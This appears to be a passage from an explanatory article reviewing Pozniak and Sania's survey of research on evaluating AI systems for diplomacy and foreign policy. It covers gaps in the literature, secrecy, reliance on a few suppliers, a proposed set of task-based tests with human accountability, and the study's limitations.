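That check doesn't rule out a substantial number of missed papers. Even if the 500 were a random sample, finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or some 470 missed papers among the roughly 78,600 remaining records. The real number is probably far smaller, since the search terms were broad. But Jensen and colleagues' 2025 foreign policy benchmark, which Pozniak and Sania cite, is also missing from the 12. The total therefore depends on which collections they searched and which papers they counted, though a few dozen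 more would still be a very small share.

Pozniak and Sania call the other five papers "direct real-world" evaluations. The label refers to subject matter, and it includes studies with invented settings, such as Rivera and colleagues' fictional countries and Lamparth and colleagues' imaginary Taiwan crisis. So even the most relevant research mostly shows how models behave in tests, not what happens when a foreign ministry relies on one.

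Pozniak and Sania attribute much of this gap to secrecy. Governments don't want rivals to know which tasks they give to AI, what data it uses or how they test it. Suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons to keep quiet about failures. The most important uses are therefore the hardest to see. Secrecy also helps explain why public consultations dominate the record, since a mediator who wants thousands of people to take part in a consultation has to tell them about it.

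Their second concern is that many ministries may depend on a few suppliers. A flaw in one model could mislead several allies at once. Rivals can also exploit a shared model by testing proposals on their own copy, as they could with a sealed mediator. Outsiders can't easily measure how common this dependence is because many of the contracts are secret. Switching suppliers also becomes harder as a ministry builds its systems around one.

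Pozniak and Sania propose testing a model on limited tasks, with an official responsible for each decision, instead of asking whether it is good at diplomacy.

| Task | What the system produces | What testers would check |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the parties | A list of their interests and constraints | Omissions, sources and stated uncertainty |
| Detecting escalation | A risk assessment with evidence | False alarms, and resistance to deception |
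| Generating options | A menu of policies | Legality, trade-offs and peaceful alternatives |
| Reviewing a draft | Clauses that need attention | Accurate citations, and ambiguities it missed |
| Tracking compliance | A judgement on whether parties keep the deal | Consistency over time, and handling of conflicting reports |

For each task, researchers would write a "task card" that sets out the scenario, the information available, how that information might be distorted and when the system should admit uncertainty. They would also decide in advance which answers they can mark directly, which need expert judgement and which nobody can settle. Where possible, they would compare the system alone, people alone and the two together.

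Suppose testers hide ten ambiguous clauses in a long draft treaty. An AI system finds eight but also flags 60 harmless clauses, while a ministry's lawyers find seven and flag ten harmless ones. The lawyers may be more useful on the last night of talks, when there is little time to read everything the system flags. Testing the lawyers and the system together would show whether the lawyers keep the clauses that only they found or drop them because the system did not flag them.

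Dividing the work this way makes it easier to check, but good results on each task don't guarantee a good result overall. If a system got each of the five tasks right 95 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 77 per cent of the time. Pozniak and Sania want a person to take responsibility at every stage, but this helps only if that person notices the mistakes.

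Pozniak and Sania admit that governments or suppliers may have better tests in secret, so the gap could be smaller in practice than in public research. They relied on titles and abstracts and did not read every paper in full. They also accept that some critics reject benchmarks for foreign policy altogether, because a score can make a political judgement look like a technical one. Better tests could also improve systems meant for coercion or deception. If a list of the ambiguities that a ministry's model tends to miss were published, for example, a rival's lawyers would know exactly which ones to use. Pozniak and Sania therefore suggest that expert panels or secure facilities handle the most sensitive tests, though the public would then have to trust the results without being able to check them.
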